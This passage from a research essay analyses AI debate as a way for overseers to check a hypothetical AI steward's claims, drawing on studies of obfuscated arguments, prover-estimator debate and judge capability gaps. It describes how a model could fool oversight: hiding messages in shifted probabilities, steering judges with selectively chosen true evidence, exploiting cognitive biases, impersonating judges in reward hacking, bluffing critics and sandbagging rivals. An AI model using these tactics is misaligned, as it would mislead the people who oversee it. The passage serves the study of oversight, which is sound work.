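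The screening still depends on which model does it. When Gao and Xiao repeated the procedure with another company's model, the two models agreed on 221 of 334 matching options and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. In three of the other four, they disagreed about which significance test to use. In the fourth, the second model never proposed adjusting for the different trends in the groups compared. Without that adjustment, the published conclusion held in 46% of the analyses, compared with 10% when it was included. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models, but that would help only with omissions that the models don't share. In their study of stock-market trading, none of the 150 agents used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen, though the wording of the task may have steered the agents away from it.

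A count of analyses can also mislead if nobody has tested them. In one of the ten papers, 91 of 192 analyses supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an effect before the treatment began. Overseers should therefore run placebo tests on the disease models before calculating how unusual the steward's baseline is.

A screener that can't see the results may still be able to tell which side an option favours. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict, from a description of an immigration analysis alone, whether its result would be positive or negative. Given one analysis of each kind, it picked out the positive one about 92% of the time. The steward and its rival could make similar predictions about disease models, so they would argue over the list much as they would have over the results.

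The rivals would at least be arguing about something specific. In eight of Gao and Xiao's ten papers, some analyses supported the published conclusion. In each of those eight, changing one choice moved the share of supporting analyses by at least 15 percentage points, and in one case by 93. In the disease dispute, the decisive choice is probably the emergence rate of new pathogens. If the screener finds both sides' estimates defensible, the judge still won't know which baseline to believe.

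## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In a dispute over one emergence rate, both systems know which claim is contested. But the steward could instead rest its baseline on so many steps that the rival cannot find the error, even though it knows the conclusion is wrong. Researchers call a false argument obfuscated when its error is too hard for either side to find. The steward may have built such an argument in good faith.

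### Debates about physics

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, one debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, another defended a wrong one, and a judge who knew less physics had up to ten minutes to decide. One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

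In free discussion, even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour were unreliable, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and drew attention away from their weak points. The team then made debaters break their arguments into short claims and debate one at a time. Dishonest debaters responded by exploiting vague wording. One argued that an iceberg's displacement increases when its trapped air escapes, using "the iceberg" to include the air in one claim and exclude it in another.

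Cross-examining copies of the opponent helped with this. Either meaning of "the iceberg" made one of the claims false, and inconsistent answers gave the opponent away. (People can't be copied, so the team proposed substitutes, such as putting the question to a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.)

Cross-examination makes a debater commit to the details of an argument, but this doesn't help if the honest debater has all the details and still can't find the error. This happened when Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, suggested that water would squirt farther from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong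 but could not find the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, as far as they could tell, they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying, and they had no solution.

### One error in a thousand steps

Suppose the steward's baseline rests on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be sound. The chance that all are sound is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The rival has good reason to doubt the conclusion, but it has to name a faulty step, and any given step is almost certainly sound. If exactly one step is faulty, checking 100 at random gives only a 10% chance of finding it.

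An AI rival could easily read 1,000 steps. It would struggle if each step took an investigation to check, or if the full argument were too long for anyone to write out. The protocols that keep the honest side's work manageable avoid obfuscation by requiring the steward to write out every step in terms a person could judge, which is impractical for very long arguments.

It takes surprisingly little knowledge to build an obfuscated argument. Suppose the steward wants to defend the false claim that at least 5.0 million people would have died. It picks a statement that is as likely to be true as false, such as that a certain virus was already spreading between people when it took office. It then makes two claims:

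1. The virus was spreading.
2. If the virus was spreading, at least 5.0 million people would have died.

Together these two claims imply the conclusion. In formal logic an "if" statement counts as true when its first half is false, so exactly one of the two claims is false. Nobody can tell which without knowing about the virus. The steward can split each claim again using another uncertain statement. Barnes and Christiano show that exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and each is about 99.9% likely to be true.

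The judge can't reject all long arguments, because some true claims need them. If a correct baseline rests on 1,000 steps, a dishonest rival can say that one of them is probably wrong without saying which. Whether the baseline is correct or flawed, the judge sees a long argument, a rival who insists that it contains an error somewhere, and a few sampled steps that are correct.

### Betting on the rival's estimates

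Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, remove the need for the rival to find the error. One AI system, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. With the steward as prover and the rival as estimator, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The steward states its claim, and the rival gives a probability that the claim is true.
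2. The steward says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The rival gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A program works out what those probabilities imply for the original claim. If they differ from the rival's first estimate in the direction the steward named, the steward gains. If they differ in the other direction, it loses.
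5. The steward picks one subclaim, and the two sides repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it. The steward gains or loses depending on whether the rival's probability was wrong in the direction the steward named.

The rival loses whatever the steward gains, and the stakes rise each round. The steward also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if the rival thinks the steward's answer is probably right.

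To see why the rival is safe when neither side can find the flaw, suppose the steward splits a false claim into 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. The rival says that the claim is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is therefore 99.9% likely to be true. These estimates fit together, so the steward gains nothing from step 4. It must now pick a step and say which way the 99.9% is mistaken. If it says "too low", it gains 0.001 when the step is true and loses 0.999 when the step is false. On average it gets

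0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

Saying "too high" also gives an average of zero. The steward could do better only if it knew something about where the error was.

Suppose the claim is true and well supported, but the rival gives it a probability of 20%. The steward objects that this is too low. If the rival gives the subclaims high probabilities, they contradict the 20% and the steward gains. If it gives them low probabilities, the steward pursues the one the rival has undervalued most. Eventually the rival either contradicts itself or reaches a person who confirms something it had called improbable, when the stakes are highest.

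Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results that together give the prover a reason to answer honestly. The first, completeness, applies to a prover that can answer every subclaim correctly and whose argument is not too sensitive to errors. Such a prover receives an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, where d is the number of rounds of splitting and ρ measures the sensitivity. The second, soundness, is that for any prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error term. With ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting, a steward that is always right receives an average of at least 1/64 per debate, and one that is right half the time can be limited to slightly more than 1/128.

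The estimator in the soundness proof needs more computing power than the prover, but only by a limited factor. This factor grows quickly with q, the number of subclaims per round, because it includes 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Real debates would therefore split each claim into a few parts at a time and reach 1,000 steps over several rounds.

The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one by starting with uniform probabilities and correcting them wherever the prover could tell them apart from the truth, which requires knowing the right answers. When the answers are unknown, training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The estimator also has to suit the particular prover it faces. It limits the prover's reward only on average over many questions, and a judge deciding whether to believe one baseline would want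 a stronger guarantee.

The theory also assumes that the two sides have similar knowledge. Irving said in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), his post with Brown-Cohen, that a prover could hide things from an estimator if the estimator was a very different or weaker model. A copy of the steward would come closer to meeting this requirement than a competitor's system would.

### Arguments that can survive errors

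Completeness depends on a property called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong, regardless of how the errors are correlated.

Suppose the steward claims that most of 90 studies support its view of a disease, and 60 of them do. If 15 of those 60, picked at random, were wrong, only 45 would be left, which is half of the 90, and the claim would certainly fail. Each of the 60 would have only a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ = 1/0.25 = 4. In a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be sound, one error at a random step is enough to make the conclusion fail. Each step then has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so ρ = 1/0.001 = 1,000.

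Without stability, a dishonest rival can defeat a true claim by asserting that exactly one of its 1,000 steps is wrong and giving each step a 99.9% probability of being true. Every step is in fact true, but the steward can win only 0.001 by proving one of them. An honest rival would give the same estimates for a false claim, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and denies credit in both.

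The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The earlier version defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true considered on its own, so it has to allow for errors that occur together, as in the example of the 15 studies.

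For the earlier version, Brown-Cohen and Irving described a way to make arguments stable by supporting each basic claim with many independent pieces of evidence. They left open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge could tell that it was independent. In a comment, Barnes praised the theory but said it did not solve the original physics examples and excluded any argument, such as a proof, in which every step has to be right.

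### Letting the rival object to a delicate argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The steward splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The rival can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, and the steward loses if a calculation confirms this. Otherwise, the rival picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the two sides repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one a person can check.

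If the steward says 60 of 90 studies support its claim and the majority don't, it must be wrong about at least 15 of the 60. Checking one of the 60 at random therefore has at least a 25% chance of finding an error. If the steward had claimed 50 of 99 studies, a single error would overturn the majority, and the rival could win by pointing this out.

The rival only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion. It doesn't have to know which subclaims are false, or even estimate their probabilities, so the protocol may suit a rival less capable than the steward. The guarantee applies to each question separately, and following the rules honestly is the best strategy for both sides, whatever the other does.

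The chance of catching a false claim in one run is at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64. A person checks one claim per run, so 191 runs give at least a 95% chance of catching the false claim with 191 human checks. If each claim splits into 90, checking everything would mean judging 90³, or 729,000, claims.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and getting answers. To be right 95% of the time, the rival and the judge together need at least 0.9 × ρᵈ checks, or 58 in this example. For the chain of 1,000 steps, they need at least 900. So the new protocol doesn't work for delicate arguments, and any protocol that did would have to use more information about how people judge than their answers provide.

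### Could a civilization's baseline be stable?

A baseline's stability depends partly on how much the steward claims. Suppose, as before, that both sides accept a death toll of 3.2 million from known diseases. The steward says that it contained 45 outbreaks of new diseases that would each have killed another 40,000 people, for a total of 5.0 million. This argument has 180 steps, because four things must be true of each outbreak: the virus was passing between people, the local population had no immunity, infected people had already travelled elsewhere, and the old health ministry would have failed to contain it.

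| Claim about the baseline | Lives saved | Outbreaks that must be wrong to overturn it | Checks for a 95% chance of catching a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5.0 million | 2.0 million | 1 | More than 160 |
| At least 4.6 million | 1.6 million | 11 | 48 |
| At least 4.0 million | 1.0 million | 26 | 20 |

The claim of 5.0 million is no better supported than the weakest of its 180 steps. If the steward claims a fifth less credit, the same evidence supports the smaller claim with a wide margin for error. A judge who can make at most 50 checks can test a baseline of 4.6 million but not one of 5.0 million, so the steward has a reason to claim less than its best estimate.

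The proof of completeness assumes that an honest steward gets every subclaim right. If the steward is mistaken about one of the 180 steps, 48 checks have about a 23% chance of finding the mistake, even though the baseline of 4.6 million would still hold. The judge should therefore consider how often checks fail. If the baseline is false, at least one check in 16 should fail on average, compared with one in 180 for a single honest mistake.

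The outbreaks may not be independent. If the old ministries would have developed a vaccine that worked against all the new diseases, all 45 claims fail together. The steward can add a subclaim that no such vaccine would have existed, which raises ρ for the first split only from about 4.1 to 5.1. The rival would pick the new subclaim about a fifth of the time, so a shared assumption is easy to find once the steward has stated it.

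Checking it is much harder. Records might settle the first three steps for each outbreak, but not whether a ministry would have contained the outbreak or developed a vaccine. Both protocols also take a person's verdict as the truth, so if people tend to underestimate the old ministries, the steward can win with a false baseline and a perfectly stable argument.

Stability is harder to achieve when the steward claims to have prevented a single large disaster. Suppose it claims to have averted a war, and its argument has 200 steps that must all be sound. If each step is independently 99.9% likely to be sound, the claim is about 82% likely to be true. But if one step is flawed, the judge would have only a 25% chance of finding it by checking 50 steps at random, so passing those checks would be weak evidence that the whole argument is sound.

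### Who pays for the uncertainty

In both protocols, the steward bears the burden of proof. If it can't produce a stable argument, it gets no credit, even if its claim is true and both sides know it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when the danger is a false claim that nobody can refute. But if people use credit to decide whether to keep the steward, they might dismiss one that had prevented a war.

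The rule could also influence how the steward governs. A thousand village clinics produce a thousand separate pieces of evidence, while the only evidence of the benefit of preventing a pandemic may be one long argument about what would have happened otherwise. A steward that wants credit may therefore favour clinics, even if preventing the pandemic would save more lives.

Overseers could reduce the bias against the steward by making the rival prove its own claims. In one debate, the steward would try to prove a lower bound on the baseline, and in another the rival would try to prove an upper bound. If the steward proved a lower bound of 3.6 million and the rival an upper bound of 4.6 million, the judge could conclude that between 0.6 and 1.6 million lives were saved. Claims that neither side could prove would widen this range without counting against either side.

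### How much experiments have shown

Most of the direct evidence that obfuscation occurs in practice comes from the physics debates, in which a small group of researchers and contractors wrote the arguments. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The debates show that skilled people can fail to find such flaws, but not how often AI systems would.

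Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) reports what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and questions about long reading passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the provers barely changed their behaviour. One larger prover split claims into parts that had little to do with the original claims. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation and don't think their results refute the theory. The training failed before the experiment could test whether an estimator can resist a hidden flaw.

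Other forms of debate training have done better on a related problem, in which models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics tasks with known answers. When a single model trained on an AI judge's scores, the scores kept rising while its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem. *debate with self play best of n optimization* tested debate on coding, puzzles and formal proofs, and found that adding rounds made the judge harder to exploit in settings where exploitation occurred. But optimising both sides worked no better than optimising the proposer against a fixed critic. These results are encouraging for debate in general, but even a judge that is hard to exploit can face an argument whose error nobody can find.

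In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said that most experiments since the original debate proposal had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and that his group hoped to build datasets to look for it. Barnes wanted studies in which well-trained judges engage deeply with the arguments. She thought researchers should ask whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability, and considered beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin too low a standard.

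## When the steward is more capable than its rivals or its judge

Prover-estimator debate assumes that the steward and the rival have similar knowledge, and every form of debate ends with a judge who has to understand something. A steward fit to run much of civilization might be more capable than its rivals, its judge or both. Each gap would harm the disease dispute in a different way.

### Two gaps

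Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the steward's baseline of 5.0 million contains a serious error. A rival as capable as the steward would find such an error 90% of the time, and it never objects when there is no error. If this rival stays silent, the chance of an error falls to about 9%. A much weaker rival finds only 30% of such errors, so its silence is weaker evidence and lowers the chance only to about 41%.

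Now suppose the rival is as capable as the steward and finds the error, but the judge is much less capable than either. Such a judge might uphold 55% of sound objections and 50% of unsound ones. If half of all objections are sound, only about 52% of those the judge upholds are sound.

A more capable rival could match the steward, but the steward would still be more capable than the judge. Breaking the dispute into simpler steps would help the judge, but the rival would still have to find the error in the steward's claim. Most debate experiments put two copies of the same model in front of a weaker judge, so they provide much more evidence about the gap between debaters and judge than about the gap between steward and rival.

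### Human and AI judges

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. The experiments with human judges had 507 participants, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose between two statements, then saw a debate or heard from a single consultant, and chose again. The researchers also tested AI judges weaker than the debaters:

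| Judge | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's accuracy improved with debate but not with consultancy, though those who read debates started ten points lower and had more room to improve. Final accuracy, 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, is probably the fairer comparison. Guessing would be right half the time, so one person judging a steward's baseline this accurately would be a weak check.

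Groups did better when they simply voted, and discussing the debate first added nothing. Confident judgments were also more accurate. Those made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of judgments. If overseers acted only on confident verdicts, they would leave most disputes undecided.

Debate had less to add because the AI judges already knew most of the answers, but that doesn't explain why some judges got worse. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, though it also did worse after consultancy. Gemma, a small open model, ended up no better than a coin toss. When the researchers instructed judges to start with a true or false belief, debate significantly improved two of five commercial models and none of the three open ones. Panels of seven judges from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion, while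 panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. These results suggest testing a weaker AI before using it as a cheaper judge.

Hearing only the steward can make a judge more accurate when the steward is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested AI judges on claims about Covid-19 and the climate. A consultant who argued for the truth raised their accuracy more than a debate did, but one who argued for a falsehood lowered it sharply, and debate gave steadier results. If the steward is nearly always right, adding a rival may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat in most years, while helping to protect the judge in a year when the steward is badly wrong.

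### Persuasion that has nothing to do with the evidence

A capable debater might also win by exploiting the judge's habits of mind. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. The researchers then had an AI rewrite one side's arguments to exploit one of four biases:

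- anchoring, or giving too much weight to whatever comes first
- overlooking logical fallacies
- trusting jargon
- mistaking length for quality

The researchers applied each technique to the true accusation in some debates and to the false one in others. This produced 64 altered debates, which they compared with four unaltered ones. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit.

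The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few participants to establish an effect for any single technique. Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used a technique. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, so noticing the technique may offer some protection.

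If only the steward used such techniques and the effect carried over unchanged, the accuracy of human judges would fall from 57.6% to 49%, erasing most of their gain from debate. The real effect could be smaller, because Liu and colleagues didn't alter the other side's speeches, so the opponent couldn't point out the padding or the fallacy. They also kept only alterations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The effect could also be larger, because they didn't tailor the arguments to individual readers, as a steward could after dealing with the same judges for ten years.

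Participants were right 63% of the time when the true accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order looks like a bigger problem than rhetoric, but each story used only one order, so the two stories in which the true accuser spoke second may have been harder. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the opposite pattern on subjective questions, where the second speaker had an advantage. Overseers can deal with either effect by having both sides submit their arguments at the same time and showing them in both orders.

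Debate also depends on the truth being easier to argue for. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that the truth had a significant advantage when people did the persuading, but not when AI systems did. Falsehoods were at a disadvantage mainly when the listener was already confident of the truth, and few people would be confident about how many deaths a different government would have allowed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models argued more persuasively for what they already believed. That would help an honest steward just as much if its baseline were mistaken as if it were correct.

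### When an opponent helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model answered programming problems or logic puzzles, and a weaker judge decided whether each answer was right. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. In the consultancy condition, the judge heard only the first copy defending its answer.

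Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. One of the three gains shrank to 7 points under a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, and accepting wrong answers is the kind of mistake that would give a steward too much credit.

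Debate helped in the pairs where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the pairs where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked independently in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but this explanation makes sense.

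Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case of each kind. In the first, a program had to construct a tree, a branching diagram, with *n* points and a required total *s* for the sizes of its branches. It rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program would have accepted this request even though the minimum for three points is 5, so the judge changed its verdict.

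In the second case, the program failed when *n* was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks that listed a special rule for *n* = 0, which the program did not contain, and then confidently rejected the objection. The rival in the disease dispute could likewise point to a country where the steward's model predicts 300,000 deaths from a virus that never arrived there. This objection would be strong, but it would succeed only if the judge checked the country's records.

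Elasky and colleagues recommend checking for both conditions before using debate. For the disease dispute, overseers could collect old forecasts whose outcomes are now known and ask the judge and the rival separately which were sound. If the rival does no better than the judge, its objections probably won't help. The test can cover only forecasts with known outcomes, so a rival might pass it and still judge identifying assumptions poorly.

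Replies added very little in the three successful pairs, where a judge who saw only the answer and one critique gave the same verdict as a judge who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two opposing cases by debaters who hadn't seen each other's arguments. If that holds for baselines, overseers could ask for one objection at a time and give a more capable steward fewer chances to explain it away.

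### Training debaters against a weak judge

A model that trains on thousands of verdicts can find weaknesses in its judge that a model arguing once would miss. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a single model to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against. Neither reward took the correct answer into account.

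Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate training and 72.6% without a critic. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain was modest, but with debate the judge also remained about as good at recognising correct solutions throughout training. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time. The judge's responses meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

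The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this. The researchers believe that in current debate training, players will normally learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a word limit also prevents a critic from properly explaining a subtle error, which a rival disputing ten years of disease modelling would often need to do.

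The weaker judge could not reason before answering and had to respond in fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the critic began to bluff by inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level debate achieved with the normal judge. Replies may therefore matter more when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to bluff.

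Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to argue as strongly as possible against every solution, but training led them to the same behaviour, including petty objections to the wording of problems. The researchers also tried rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the true verdict. It learned only slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or inconsistent. Overseers who want an honest rival will therefore have to reward it for honesty, and even then it may learn very little if the judge is poor.

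Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied how much a judge's mistakes can damage what debaters learn. They constructed problems in which learners can make at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but *k* wrong verdicts force them to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. With *d* = 10 and *k* = 20, that is on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning, where the system is shown the answers directly, 20 wrong answers would lead to about 20 mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. These are worst cases, but they show that a judge who is right 98% of the time may train debaters that are wrong far more than 2% of the time.

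### How success might change as the gap grows

Present-day experiments can test only moderate gaps, so predictions about a steward far beyond its judge have to come from a model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, based theirs on Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. If the overseer has a rating of G and the system it oversees has a rating of H, the overseer's chance of success is

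p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower succeeds one time in 11, or about 9%.

A model that is good in general isn't necessarily good at oversight. Engels and colleagues therefore used four games and, for each game, rated every model separately as the overseer and as the system being overseen. They compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In their theory, a model's rating for a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises with general ability, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps.

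In the debate game, the overseer is the judge and succeeds by choosing the correct side. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. This is encouraging for debate, since the judge's capability seems to matter more than the debaters'. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) had found that judges were slightly more accurate with more persuasive debaters.

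Engels and colleagues also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain fails if any check fails. Suppose the final system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points above it at the game, and that both kinds of game rating rise one point for each point of general ability. By their formula, checking the final system directly succeeds 15% of the time. Adding one intermediate system raises this to 18%, because each step is easier, but adding a second lowers it to 16%, because there are more steps that can fail.

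With the best number of steps and a general gap of 400 points, they estimate these success rates:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where players look for a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping, in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games is misleading because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while random play almost never wins those games. A judge who starts out undecided between baselines of 5.0 million and 3.4 million should be only 51.7% confident in the one favored by a verdict that reliable.

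The 51.7% figure is also an extrapolation, since the strongest model in the debate test was only 274 points above the weakest. The test used models from early 2025 or before and 20 questions from each of four collections. The figure is for a gap between the judge and the debaters, so it does not measure what happens when the steward is 400 points above its rival.

### Steering the judge with true statements

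Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can leave the judge with a false impression. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, distinguish a debater's official aim, such as winning, from a hidden aim, such as suggesting something the judge wasn't asked about. Many accurate arguments may be enough to win, and the debater can choose the ones that also serve its hidden aim. In their example, a debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance.

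The steward could do this in the disease dispute. Suppose again that it contained 45 outbreaks that would each have killed 40,000 people, in addition to 3.2 million deaths from known diseases. To prove a baseline of at least 4.0 million, it needs only 20 of those outbreaks, and there are about three trillion ways to choose them. Suppose the old health ministries would have failed to contain 20 of the outbreaks because they were badly run, and the other 25 because they were short of money. A steward that wants to keep its job can present only the 20 failures caused by bad management. Every statement is true and the verdict is correct, but the judge will probably conclude that giving the ministries more money would be pointless.

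The rival has no false statement to attack. It could present the other 25 cases, but a judge who rules only on the baseline might dismiss them as irrelevant. Overseers could avoid much of the problem by choosing the 20 outbreaks at random, or by letting the rival pick half of them.

Holland and colleagues worked out the mathematics for the protocol in which the steward states a probability at each step and the rival can stop to challenge it. A steward can hide a yes-or-no message by shifting all its probabilities slightly up for yes and slightly down for no. If the computation doesn't magnify errors (K = 1), shifts of less than 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, hardly affect the steward's chance of winning. But if Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps, the information about the message in the record grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it levels off. With shifts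 close to 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so steering this way would need an extremely long debate, while choosing among outbreaks would work in a short one.

As a partial remedy, the rival can object to a pattern as well as to a single step. The judge then checks whether the steward's recent probabilities have leaned the same way on average. The judge can detect a smaller lean in a longer series, and about 256 steps are enough to catch a shift of 1/2,400. A steward that kept shifting its probabilities that much would win at most one debate in 150, while an honest steward with a true claim would win at least three in five. The judge has to do more work because it must check the whole series.

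The theorem is about how much information the record contains, and doesn't establish that anyone's beliefs would change. In a related test by Carro and colleagues, some participants read a debate and were then asked about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. So there is little evidence yet that a debate about one claim changes what people believe about others, although these debaters weren't trying to do that.

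### Finding one flaw or building a whole baseline

The rival may not need to be as capable as the steward if finding one serious flaw is easier than building a baseline. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that a stronger model's answers improved when it revised them using a weaker model's critiques. In one case, the weaker model could solve 40% of a set of competition maths problems and the stronger one 72%. Poor critiques reduced the benefit, and with enough attempts the worst ones made the stronger model do slightly worse than it did with no critique.

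Other evidence suggests that the advantage shrinks as the gap grows. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models could find wrong steps in solutions to very hard mathematics problems. The three models it examined most closely all caught errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in solutions by the other two. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly every step as correct, so it missed the stronger models' errors. A weak rival might approve the steward's baseline in the same way, and the public could mistake its approval for a successful test.

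A more capable steward would probably make fewer errors, and those it made would be harder to spot. If its baseline has ten serious errors and the rival has a 20% chance of finding each, the rival has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If there are only two errors and the rival has a 5% chance of finding each, that falls to about 10%. Having fewer errors would be an improvement if the remaining ones were small, but a single wrong assumption about new pathogens could account for most of the 1.6 million gap.

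The steward can also make the rival's task harder. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) predicts that stronger debaters will sometimes win from positions that favour their opponents, as strong Go players do, and that a losing debater may complicate the dispute on purpose. The steward could answer an objection by adding another layer to its model, which might produce an obfuscated argument.

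In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, including in the two pairs where debate failed. Being good at finding flaws was not enough when the judge could find them as well. So the rival can be weaker than the steward, but it has to be better than the judge at finding flaws and able to point to something the judge can check.

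Overseers could estimate the gap between steward and rival by planting 50 errors in copies of the steward's disease model. A rival that finds 45 of them is a much better check than one that finds 15. But the steward's own mistakes may be harder to find than any that people can invent, and a rival that finds only 15 might be underperforming on purpose.

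## Collusion and shared error among rivals

If a rival does not object to the steward's baseline of 5.0 million, it may have searched hard and found nothing wrong, deliberately withheld an objection, or made the same error as the steward.

### Three kinds of misleading agreement

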